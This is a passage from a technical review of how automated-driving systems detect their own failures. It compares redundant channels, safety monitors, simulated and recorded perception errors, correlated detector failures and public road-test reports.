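Turning a hazard into a file that a simulator can replay takes up to 12 seconds, so the software saves only a short text record during the drive. A separate program creates the file later.

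### The missing comparison and the follow-up study

The study did not switch off either kind of indicator, so it cannot show how much one adds to the other. The only single-channel indicator in the hazard rules is smoothness of the planned path, and it is always joined to the other conditions by "and". It might therefore have raised precision, but it could not have found a hazard that the other conditions missed.

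Selva Kumar suggests another rule that would make more use of both kinds of indicator, but did not test it. When something crosses in front of the car, the channels' plans tend to diverge, each channel changes its own plan, and the safety scores fall. Together, these signs might identify a crossing cyclist. If only channel B detected the cyclist, though, only B's plan would change, so the rule would have to accept a change in either channel.

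The March 2025 follow-up by Hanselaar and colleagues used the same two driving systems but left out smoothness and plan consistency. Its recall was 87%, almost the same as the thesis's pooled figure, though nearly half of the hazards it reported were unrealistic.

The two studies differ too much to show that the single-channel indicators had been preventing false alarms without affecting recall. The follow-up was not limited to the thesis's three hazards. In the follow-up, the operator also judged whether the reported hazards were realistic, whereas the thesis accepted hazards that existed only in the merged world model. This difference in scoring could account for much of the gap in precision.

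The follow-up adds a way to trace a hazard to part of a channel. Of 125 contributing issues, it attributed 67 to motion plans, 49 to world models and 6 to localization, with 3 unexplained. (The route figures for motion plans add up to 68, apparently because one entry is one too high.) Engineers can use this breakdown to decide where to look first, although the abstract does not give the share of attributions that were correct.

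The test set-up came from *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024), the same group's study of arbitration. In that study, the car was safer and could keep driving automatically more of the time when the Safety Shell chose between channels than when either channel drove alone. This supports comparing channels while driving, but it does not measure how many failures an indicator detects.

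Selva Kumar's recordings could provide the missing measurement without new drives. Replaying them with the smoothness condition removed would show how many false alarms the condition prevents and how many real hazards it hides. Counting how often single-channel and cross-channel indicators are violated at the same moments would show how much they overlap.

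## Simulations with failures in chosen channels

Replaying Selva Kumar's recordings can only show how indicators respond to the failures that occurred on those six drives. In their 2023 study of the Safety Shell, Hanselaar and colleagues instead inserted known failures into one channel, then the same failures into two, and compared how well different monitoring designs handled them.

### Monitor designs and their blind spots

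Each design tests a planned trajectory for danger, but the designs differ in which world models they use and what the car does if the test fails.

| Design | World models used in the test | Response to danger | Undetectable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-model monitor | The channel's own | Withhold or restrict the plan | Any in that world model |
| Backup monitor | One extra, often simpler | Emergency braking | Those in both world models |
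| Backup monitor with comparison | One extra, also compared directly with the channel's own | Emergency braking | Those in both world models |
| Merged free space | One extra | Plan only through space that is free in both, otherwise brake | Those in both world models |
| Three-model monitor | Two extra | Restrict steering and braking to preset safe actions | Those in all three world models |
| Safety Shell | Those of all other channels | Switch channel, brake as a last resort | Those in all world models |

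Only the own-model monitor is purely single-channel. The simulations didn't include it or the backup monitor with comparison, so the own-model monitor's blind spot is inferred from its design rather than measured.

Merging free space deals with errors before they reach the plan. If A misses a pedestrian who is in the extra world model, A's planner still steers around them. A ghost object leads to a detour instead of an emergency stop. However, merging makes driving more cautious and creates a risk that engineers develop the two perception systems so closely together that both systems make the same mistakes.

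### Last safe intervention time

A predicted collision three seconds away does not require an immediate response, so the Safety Shell calculates how much longer the car can follow its current plan and still avoid the danger by braking hard. For each tenth of a second t, the software builds a path that follows the plan until t and then brakes. The last safe intervention time is the largest t for which the risk on this path stays below the limit in every world model.

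Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 m from the cyclist's path, and must stop before reaching it. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 6.25 m, so the car can travel another 23.75 m before it has to brake. The last safe intervention time is therefore almost 2.4 seconds.

In the simulations, a plan counted as safe enough if this time was at least 1.9 seconds. Below that, the Shell could switch to another channel with a safe plan, but each channel had its own consideration time, which delayed the switch. B's was 1.5 seconds. At the junction, the Shell would hand control to B about 21 m from the cyclist's path, where B could still stop by braking gently, at 2.4 m/s². If no channel had a safe plan, emergency braking would start with 0.4 seconds left, about 10 m from the path.

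Hanselaar and colleagues suggest a starting value for the consideration time based on how hard a channel should have to brake:

consideration time = (1/v) × [ v²/(2a) − v²/(2a_max) ]

Here v is the car's speed, a is the desired deceleration for the channel, and a_max is the deceleration in emergency braking. At 20 m/s, with a = 4.5 m/s² and a_max = 8 m/s², the time is about one second. A channel that is uncomfortable or prone to false alarms can be given a shorter time, so that the Shell switches to it later.

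The delay gives a channel time to correct itself. In the test where A places a pedestrian too far from the road, A keeps control while the last safe intervention time is 1.6 seconds, and B takes over at the next update, when it is 1.5 seconds. If A had corrected the pedestrian's position between those updates, the car would not have switched to B. A record of switches would therefore omit some of the failures that the risk cross-check found.

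### Seven tests with one or two failing channels

The inserted failures were all functional insufficiencies. Ordinary monitoring can be enough for faults. *A Distributed Safety Mechanism using Middleware and Hypervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, in experiments with Apollo, a safety mechanism detected inserted faults and stopped the car when necessary.

| Test | Scene | Inserted failure |
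|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vehicle merges into the car's lane | The world model predicts that it will stop instead |
| 2 | A pedestrian walks in the car's lane | The pedestrian is missing |
| 3 | The car turns left as a vehicle approaches from the opposite direction | The vehicle is missing |
| 4 | A pedestrian approaches the same junction | The pedestrian's position is too far from the junction |
| 5 | A pedestrian is about to cross the road | The pedestrian's position is too far from the road |
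| 6 | Same as test 1 | The plan ignores a correctly predicted merge |
| 7 | Same as test 2 | The plan ignores a correctly detected pedestrian |

Hanselaar and colleagues ran each test at 18 speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. Apart from the inserted failure, every world model was accurate, including its predictions for the next three seconds.

With the failure only in A, every monitored design avoided every collision. Without a monitor, the car crashed in 78% of runs in test 1 and in all runs of the other tests. The monitored designs differed in how often the car reached its goal:

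| Failure in A only | No monitor | Backup monitor | Merged free space | Three-model monitor | Shell, two channels | Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction (1) | 22% | 0% | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed object (2, 3) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong location (4, 5) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous plan (6, 7) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

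The next table shows the results when A and B have the same failure. The first figure is the share of runs with a collision, and the second is the share that reached the goal.

| Failure in A and B | No monitor | Backup monitor | Merged free space | Three-model monitor | Shell, two channels | Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction (1) | 78% / 22% | 72% / 0% | – | 0% / 100% | 72% / 28% | 0% / 94% |
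| Missed object (2, 3) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Wrong location (4, 5) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Dangerous plan (6, 7) | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% |

The collision figures depend on whether at least one world model is correct. The backup monitor and the two-channel Shell have identical collision rates in every row, even though the Shell has a complete second driving system. The extra planner only gives the vehicle a way to continue its journey. The same is true of the two designs with three world models, neither of which had a collision.

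The monitored designs detected the dangerous plans even when both channels made them, because the world models were correct. An own-model monitor should also detect these failures, but it should miss the errors in tests 1 to 5 for as long as they persist, even when only channel A fails.

The third channel prevented every collision in these seven tests, although its top speed was only 50 km/h. In one run, where the car was meant to drive at 90 km/h, that limit kept it from reaching the goal in time. No test put the same failure in all three channels, so the 0% collision rate depends on the third channel detecting what the others miss.

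The designs also differed in how hard they braked. When the failure was only in A, the Shell avoided emergency braking in tests 2 to 7 by switching channels, and in test 1 at speeds below 10 m/s. When the failure was in both A and B, the three-model monitor braked at 8 m/s², which is close to the braking limit on a dry road. The three-channel Shell braked that hard only in test 1, at speeds above 10 m/s.

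### Late detections, different misses and ghosts

One channel can recover from a shared failure before the other. To simulate this, Hanselaar and colleagues hid the pedestrian or vehicle from channels A and B, then let B detect it between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds before impact. The earlier B detected it, the less often the designs with two world models crashed.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the alarm must come at least v/(2a) before impact. With braking at 8 m/s², that is 0.5 seconds for a car travelling at 8 m/s, but almost 1.6 seconds at 25 m/s. Even the earliest detection in these tests came too late for the fastest car to stop. The two-channel Shell still crashed less often than the backup monitor because it could brake along B's path, which steered around the object.

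In the test where A missed a pedestrian and B missed a vehicle in the next lane, every monitored design avoided a collision, because each world model contained the object the other lacked. The two-channel Shell braked hard, let the vehicle pass and then overtook the pedestrian.

The designs differed most clearly when B reported a ghost, a nonexistent pedestrian in the car's lane. With the backup monitor or the three-model monitor, the car braked at 8 m/s² and never reached the goal. With the merged-free-space design or either version of the Shell, it always reached the goal, and its peak braking averaged no more than 0.6 m/s². These designs could plan a path that was safe whether or not the pedestrian was real. A ghost would be harder to handle on a road with no room to pass.

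These simulations are better evidence of how a system responds to a failure than of how well it detects one. The world models differed only where the researchers had inserted an error, so the simulations lacked the small, harmless disagreements that cause false alarms in practice. Hanselaar and colleagues also acknowledge that they know of no way to measure how different two channels are, or how far their unknown weaknesses overlap. Their group's later CARLA study, *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving*, did not use this deterministic set-up, but it also focused on the response to failures.

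### Three driving systems in identical scenes

Fu and colleagues did not insert any failures. They ran Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot through eleven drives at a simulated crossroads and compared each system's output with the true scene. Ten drives had random crossing traffic, and in the other a vehicle ahead turned left. The researchers found 42 wrong outputs:

| Wrong output | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot | Total |
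|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position of the ego vehicle | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 | 23 |
| Ghost object | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong position, orientation or size of an object | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong classification of an object | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong drivable space | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong predicted path of an object | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **9** | **9** | **24** | **42** |

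More than half of the wrong outputs were missed objects. The totals cannot be used to rank the systems, because Fu and colleagues used a version of Apollo for city streets, one of Autoware.Auto for parking and one of openpilot for highways. Apollo was also the only system that displayed its predictions for other road users, so the zeros for the other two in the prediction row do not mean that they predicted well.

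The researchers highlight three cases in which Apollo was wrong and, by their account, the other systems were not. The cases involve the cyclist whom Apollo tracked later than Autoware.Auto did, the vehicle whose size Apollo overestimated, and an oncoming truck that Apollo predicted would cross the car's path. The truck case is weaker evidence because the other systems' predictions were not visible for comparison.

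The cyclist is the best example for cross-channel indicators. Comparing the channels' world models could have exposed Apollo's error before the cyclist finished crossing, if the comparison paired their objects correctly. A single-channel indicator might have responded when the bicycle suddenly appeared in Apollo's world model, but the bicycle had already crossed by then. Fu and colleagues did not calculate either kind of indicator, and the table doesn't show how many errors occurred in two systems at the same moment, so the recall of a cross-channel comparison can't be calculated from it.

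Some objects were missed because the graphics processor was overloaded and dropped video frames, not because of the perception algorithms. For demanding drives, the researchers moved the simulator to a separate computer. In a car, two otherwise different channels that share a processor could miss objects at the same time if a busy junction overloads it.

A script drove the car while the systems ran one after another, so none of them could affect what happened next. The test therefore cannot show whether switching from Apollo to Autoware.Auto would have prevented a collision.

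### End-to-end models with a separate monitor

An end-to-end driving model uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a trajectory. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated missed obstacles for one such model, TransFuser++, in the CARLA simulator. They recorded the model's driving commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle ahead. The replayed commands would be as smooth and consistent as they were on the empty road, so smoothness and plan-consistency indicators would miss this kind of failure.

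A separate monitor used geometry instead of a trained network to look for obstacles in the lidar data. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee also determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The monitor can only slow the car, so it is not a complete channel, but it provides the second view of the scene that a cross-check needs.

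| Ten runs per test | Obstacle in the lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 | 10 |
| With lidar monitor | 0 | 1 |
| With lidar monitor and lane data | 0 | 7 |

The lidar monitor prevented every collision with an obstacle in the lane, but it also stopped for nine out of ten obstacles in the next lane, which TransFuser++ could have passed safely. When the monitor used TransFuser++'s estimate of the lane boundaries, it stopped for three out of ten, because it could then ease off the accelerator for obstacles outside the lane instead of stopping.

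Using the channel's own data creates a new route for shared failures. Suppose that TransFuser++ gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes dangerous driving, f₂ the chance that the obstacle error does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the monitor. The probability of dangerous driving is then

without a monitor: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

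with an independent monitor: f₁

with a monitor that uses lane data: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With the invented values f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the results are 90%, 50% and 70%. The lane data makes the monitor less cautious, but also less effective when both outputs are wrong.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety guarantee still holds because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, by which they mean only that neither feeds into the other. Both outputs could still be wrong together if they rely on the same bad sensor data, and the analysis excludes sensor failures. They also assume that obstacles are stationary, so the guarantee does not cover the cyclist crossing the junction.

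In a separate experiment in the nuPlan simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's position to the planner instead of simply braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. Like the Shell's extra planners, this change improved the response to a failure that the monitor could already detect.

In *Argus*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) study the mistakes that end-to-end models make on their own. Their monitor predicts the motion of the car and its surroundings over the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. It enlarges the predicted outlines of other vehicles to as much as twice their normal size to allow for uncertainty. The monitor takes control only after several recent checks have raised an alarm.

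The monitor treats the car as stalled and takes over if, at every check in a series, the car has almost stopped for no valid reason. This rule could have flagged the crashed and stuck cars in Selva Kumar's recordings.

Across three end-to-end models, the monitor prevented 64% of violations and raised the average driving score by 150%. These averages combine two sets of tests. In one, the monitor used scene information derived from sensor data. In the other, the simulator supplied perfect information, as if channel B never made a mistake. The averages are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a monitor that must rely on its own perception.

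Wang and colleagues also scored the accuracy of the decisions to take control, which comes closer to measuring detection. The result was an F3 score of 0.899, where

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

This formula gives recall much more weight than precision. With perfect recall, a precision of only 47% would produce the reported score, so a high F3 does not rule out frequent false alarms.

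Driving scores are even less informative about detection. In CARLA tests reported in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving model, at 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, even though its decision accuracy was 0.49. In the same tests, CARLA could produce different outcomes even when the traffic started from the same random seed. A comparison of two indicators should therefore use the same recording for both, or many repeated drives.

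*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compared end-to-end models with conventional modular systems in critical traffic situations and found both differences and similarities in how they failed. Using one of each type as separate channels may therefore avoid some shared failures but not all, so comparing the channels would expose only some of their failures.

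## Tests on recorded data and trained perception models

Tests on recorded drives include the mistakes that trained detectors make in real traffic, and people can label the true scene afterwards to check whether an alarm was right. They usually compare a camera with a lidar, one neural network with another, or a detector with its own output a moment earlier, and rarely involve whole channels. The results apply mainly to the perception stage of a channel, and most do not show whether an error would have made a planned trajectory dangerous.

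### Flickering boxes and disagreeing sensors

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), Kang, Raghavan and colleagues wrote short programs that raise an alarm when a detector's output looks wrong. Two of them, flicker and appear, checked for changes over time in night video from a street camera. A third compared camera and lidar detections in nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and a fourth looked for overlapping boxes in both datasets. The researchers examined 50 random alarms from each check by hand.

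| Check | What sets it off | Alarms that revealed a detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle's box disappears and comes back | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Appear | A box has no counterpart in nearby frames | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Multibox | Three boxes overlap heavily | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Agree | Camera and lidar boxes do not match | 49 of 50 (98%) |

In the eight "flicker" and "appear" alarms where the detector was right, the software had lost track of which box belonged to which vehicle. Comparisons between channels can fail in the same way if they pair the wrong objects. An "agree" alarm counts as correct if either sensor is wrong, so the 98% figure does not mean that the check can identify which sensor is wrong.

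Kang and colleagues' sample program for this check counts lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. It would raise no alarm if only the camera detected a cyclist, so a complete check also has to count camera boxes that overlap no lidar box.

These figures measure precision, which is calculated from alarms alone and so does not show how many errors the checks missed. The study measured recall in one small test, on human labels. A labelling company drew 469 boxes on random frames of the street video, and 32 had the wrong class. A check that each vehicle kept the same class over time caught four of them, or 12.5%. In the other 28 cases, the vehicle may have had the same wrong class throughout or appeared in only one of the chosen frames.

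The sampling rate also limits which failures a recording can show. Kang and colleagues did not run the flicker check on nuScenes because its frames were half a second apart. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves 2.5 m in that time, and a detector could lose and recover the cyclist between frames without the recording showing it.

Some errors that the checks found in the street video were among the detector's most confident outputs, around the 94th percentile. A model's uncertainty would not reveal such errors, so it should be used with caution as a stand-in for the model's miss rate, a use Schubert and colleagues suggest for pedestrians.

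The precision figures are now mostly of historical interest. On nuScenes, the camera detector scored only 10.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure before retraining, so there were many errors to find. If a newer detector made a tenth as many of these errors and the number of false alarms stayed the same, a precision of 98% would fall to about 83%.

### Missing objects and missing labels

Hand-written rules catch only the patterns that someone thought of. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes a program that learns from labelled drives how large each type of object usually is and how fast it moves. It scores a series of detections by averaging the logarithms of their likelihoods. A truck with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 for its size in two frames and 0.21 for its speed scores

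(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

and the program ranks it against other objects.

The researchers removed the errors that the flicker, appear and multibox checks had found, then searched five recorded scenes from Lyft for more. Of the program's top suggestions, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when they picked detections that the model was unsure about. Some of the errors were boxes that stayed in view without interruption but moved or changed in unlikely ways. A single-channel check can therefore find errors in an object that never flickers, if something else about it varies.

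The same program also searched for objects that human labellers had missed. This resembles a cross-channel comparison, with the labels as channel A and a lidar detector as channel B. The program collected objects that the detector reported but the labels lacked, and ranked those with a plausible size and steady motion higher. On the Lyft scenes, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real missing objects. A simpler consistency check reached 32% with its suggestions in random order and 39% with them ordered by the detector's confidence.

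This supports combining the two kinds of indicator. Comparing the sources shows where they disagree, and checking consistency over time helps to tell whether one source missed a real object or the other detected a ghost, unless the ghost also persists.

Labels are also an imperfect reference. The researchers found label errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes. In a second set of recordings, labellers and a first audit both missed a motorcycle that was close to the car but visible for less than a second. If channel B detects such a motorcycle and channel A does not, scoring against the labels wrongly classifies B's detection as a ghost and the resulting alarm as false.

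In one thoroughly audited 15-second scene, the program found 18 of 24 missing objects, a recall of 75%. That figure excludes any objects that the auditors also missed.

### Working out which module failed

After an alarm, an engineer needs to know which module failed. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a 1960s method for finding faulty processors in a computer. It uses a diagnostic graph, in which each point is a module, such as a detector, and each line is a test that one module performs on another. The full set of test results is called a syndrome.

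A system is t-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies every failing module when no more than t modules fail. For n modules, this holds exactly when

- n ≥ 2t + 1;
- at least t other modules test each module; and
- for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The theorem assumes that a working module always judges others correctly, while a failing one may give any result.

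By the theorem, identifying even one failure requires at least three channels. With only two, a disagreement about the cyclist cannot show whether A or B is wrong.

With three channels that all check each other, one failure can be identified:

| What happens | A and B | A and C | B and C | Diagnosis if at most one channel fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel fails | agree | agree | agree | No failure |
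| A misses the cyclist | disagree | disagree | agree | A failed |
| B and C miss the cyclist | disagree | disagree | agree | A failed, wrongly |
| All three miss the cyclist | agree | agree | agree | No failure, wrongly |

The second and third rows have the same syndrome, so the diagnosis is right only if at most one channel has failed. Identifying two failures would take at least five channels, each tested by at least two others. The assumption that working channels agree is also doubtful in a car, because two working channels may have different fields of view.

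Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tried the approach on version 7 of Baidu's Apollo. They used a simulator, which supplied the true scene, and left real recordings for later work. Their 18 tests compared the number, positions and classes of objects in the outputs of the camera, lidar and radar detectors and of the software that merges them.

How many failures the graph could identify depended on how reliable the tests were:

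| Assumption about each test | Failures it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It detects any failure in the outputs it compares | 5 |
| It may pass when everything it checks has failed | 3 |
| It may pass whenever something has failed | 0 |

The last assumption is the easiest to satisfy in practice, and it removes the guarantee altogether.

### The measured gain from tests over time

Antonante and colleagues also added tests that compared each detector's output with its output a moment earlier. In theory, adding these tests can never reduce the number of failures the graph is guaranteed to identify, but the measured results were mixed. In the table, detection means noticing that something has failed, and identification means determining what has failed.

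| Method | Identification accuracy without → with tests over time | Detection accuracy without → with tests over time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most likely set of failures | 93.3% → 93.6% | 76.7% → 81.6% |
| Find the smallest set that explains the results | 91.1% → 89.3% | 89.1% → 93.3% |
| Suspect everything in a failed test | 84.9% → 83.9% | 89.1% → 85.3% |
| GIN, a neural network | 91.9% → 93.2% | 83.9% → 83.1% |

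Tests over time improved identification for three of the study's eight methods and detection for five. The clearest gain was in precision when identifying wrong outputs, which rose from about 90% to 97% for the best method. Each test set had only about 160 samples, so a change of four percentage points amounts to six or seven samples. The tests also covered just two successive moments, so a slow or intermittent error had little time to appear.

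For the reference in this study, the researchers recorded a missed or ghost object only when a detector's object count differed from the true count. A miss and a ghost could therefore cancel out, as in Selva Kumar's object count, and at most register as one object in the wrong position.

One simulated scene shows why both kinds of test are useful. A deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The disagreement raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The lidar and camera should both have detected it, but neither did, so they agreed and the alarm stopped for a few metres. Antonante and colleagues note that a better test could take into account that the deer is unlikely to have vanished. It would use earlier data to cover a gap in the comparison between sensors.

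Fields of view also complicate comparisons between vehicles. In *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), vehicles share their detections by radio, and the software divides the surroundings into small cells. For each vehicle, a cell is visible and empty, visible and occupied, or out of view. The software can therefore distinguish a real contradiction from a case in which one vehicle could not see the object.

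Many confirmed perception errors are harmless. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes an error detected by a monitor, constructs a plausible alternative scene and calculates how much riskier the car's plan would be there. In tests with nuPlan, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was twice that of the best earlier method. The calculation is similar to a risk cross-check, but the second world model is a reconstruction instead of another channel's output.

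### How often detectors fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often neural networks failed on the same images. Even networks with separate training data, different designs and different starting weights had an error correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together.

For two detectors that each fail with probability p, a correlation of ρ gives

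P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each detector misses 1% of cyclists, a correlation of 0.60 means that both miss the same cyclist 0.60% of the time, which is 60 times the rate for independent detectors. The earlier example of rain at dusk, in which both channels missed the same 0.1% of cyclists, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

Correlation also weakens a majority vote. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German overview of how to prove that a car's perception is reliable, model correlated sensor errors with a beta-binomial distribution. This lets the chance of an error vary from one situation to another. Applied to sensors that each miss 1% of cyclists, their formula gives:

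| Error correlation | Both of two sensors miss | At least two of three sensors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 0.90% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a system that needs two of three sensors to confirm a cyclist misses almost as many cyclists as a single sensor.

The figure of 0.60 should not be applied directly to cars, because the networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments classified handwritten characters and small photographs, and none of them detected objects in traffic. The researchers also imitated different sensors by giving networks up to five flat views of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation more than separate training did, but the combined system still fell well short of what independent errors would allow. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

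These results matter for how much labelled data testing requires. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving a perception system safe directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. For two independent systems, the same best-case calculation gives about 52 million, because each system can have a much higher error rate. That reduction disappears if the systems tend to fail together.

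### Estimating reliability without knowing the true scene

Labelling is expensive, so several studies have tried to estimate error rates only from disagreements between detectors. Suppose detectors A and B pass the same 1,000 cyclists, each miss 100, and never report objects that aren't there. Without labels, an engineer can estimate A's detection rate as the share of B's detections that A also made, but this estimate can be wrong.

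| | Independent misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 810 | 860 |
| Only A detects | 90 | 40 |
| Only B detects | 90 | 40 |
| Neither detects (unknown to the engineer) | 10 | 60 |
| Estimated detection rate of A | 810/900 = 90% | 860/900 = 96% |
| True detection rate of A | 90% | 90% |

The estimate is exact when the misses are independent. If most misses are shared, the detectors look more reliable than they are, because the cyclists that both miss are not counted. The engineer would estimate that both detectors missed about two cyclists (40 × 40 / 860), when they actually missed 60.

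*Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) presents a fuller method for inferring each sensor's reliability from the sensors' overlapping observations. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tested it on real data from an area that five sensors all covered. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but were not exact when compared with human labels and a high-resolution lidar.

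Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied a similar method to recorded drives from Waymo. Their estimates were close but changed with the method's settings, which is a serious problem for a manufacturer with no labels to show which settings are right. Berk and colleagues wrote in their 2018 overview that researchers had not yet fully quantified the dependence between errors in different types of sensor.

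In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to assess cars already on sale, drawing on 39,800 seconds of driving by 13 models with lane keeping assist. They compared three signals: whether the dashboard showed that the car could detect the lane, how confident a separate vision system was about the same lane, and whether the driver steered strongly within three seconds. From these, they estimated when the lane markings were hard to perceive.

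The dashboard reported a lost lane in only 47% of those difficult seconds, while the separate system had low confidence in 80% of them. In half of the separate system's longer periods of low confidence, the dashboard never reported a problem. This supports using a second perception system, although a dashboard message is not the same as a channel's internal data, because the manufacturer may program the display to ignore brief losses.

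The estimate assumes that the three signals err independently once the true condition of the lane is known. If glare caused both vision systems to err at once, the model would tend to overestimate the share of difficult seconds that each one reports. The engineer cannot test this assumption from these data alone. Three yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, which provide seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: two error rates per signal and the share of difficult seconds. The model can therefore usually fit the data perfectly whether or not the assumption is true. Two signals would provide three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so the engineer would need further assumptions or another signal.

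Yang and colleagues also found that when the separate vision system had low confidence but the dashboard gave no warning and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. This suggests that the disagreement matters for safety. But the same low-confidence vision system measured the lane position, so measurement error could explain some of the increase.

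Their analysis also shows why the total time an alarm is active can be misleading. A car that loses the lane for six minutes in an hour might have 180 losses of two seconds each or six losses of one minute each. A flicker check would respond often in the first case and rarely in the second.

### Failures that the data under-represent

Each set of data makes some failures easier to find than others:

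| Data | Failures it under-represents |
|---|---|
| Night video from a street camera | Steady misses, and any error involving cyclists or pedestrians, because the study covered only vehicles |
| nuScenes drives at two frames per second | Brief flickering, and again anything except vehicles |
| Lyft drives | Objects that both the detector and the labellers missed |
| Simulated Apollo scenes | Slow changes, and errors in localization, prediction and planning |
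| Characters and small photographs | Every error that develops over time |
| Area visible to five sensors | Errors where fewer sensors can see |
| Waymo drives assessed without labels | Objects that no sensor detected |
| Lane keeping in production cars | Missed objects, and lane errors that left all three signals normal |

Steady shared failures are the hardest to collect. Finding them requires labelling randomly chosen scenes, whether or not an indicator raised an alarm. If two channels both missed the same one in every thousand cyclists, labelling 10,000 frames with one cyclist each would reveal about ten shared misses. At Gottschalk and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 90 minutes per frame, the labelling would take about 830 to 15,000 hours.

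## Reports from vehicles on public roads

Finding shared failures in recorded data takes hundreds or thousands of hours of labelling. Vehicles on public roads meet far more situations than any labelled set contains, but a failure there usually becomes public only if a test driver takes over, someone films it, or it leads to a crash or a recall. These records show what kinds of failure occur and suggest which indicators might have detected them. They can't be used to calculate the share of failures an indicator detects, because nobody counts the failures that went unnoticed.

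### Faults and insufficiencies in California's test reports

Until 2026, companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report disengagements and their causes. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and found that functional insufficiencies had caused about five times as many as faults. Hanselaar and colleagues put the shares at 69% and 14%. In the remaining cases, the report was too vague to classify or the system had correctly ended automated driving on its own.

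The true ratio of insufficiencies to faults could be lower, because Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where the company clearly reported one. If a company reported only that the car had missed a pedestrian, a failed sensor might have been the unreported cause. But the two causes would be equally common only if about 40% of the apparent insufficiencies were hidden faults.

The same researchers found 71 scenes with wrong outputs in just over ten hours of road-test video, or about one every nine minutes. They judged 62 of these (87%) safety-critical, meaning that the error could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. Errors in the world model and the motion plan were the most common in both the videos and the disengagement reports.

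The 87% depends on what people film and what viewers notice. People may publish a drive because something went wrong, and a dangerous error is easier to spot than a harmless one. The car's display also doesn't show its world model exactly. In one of the study's examples, a traffic-light pole is missing from the screen, but the software may have detected it without drawing it.

Disengagements also have a selection problem, because a person often decides when they happen. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) summarizes an earlier study, which found that test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements in reports up to 2020, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. In effect, the driver acts as a second channel, and the disengagement doesn't show whether a second set of software would also have disagreed with the car.

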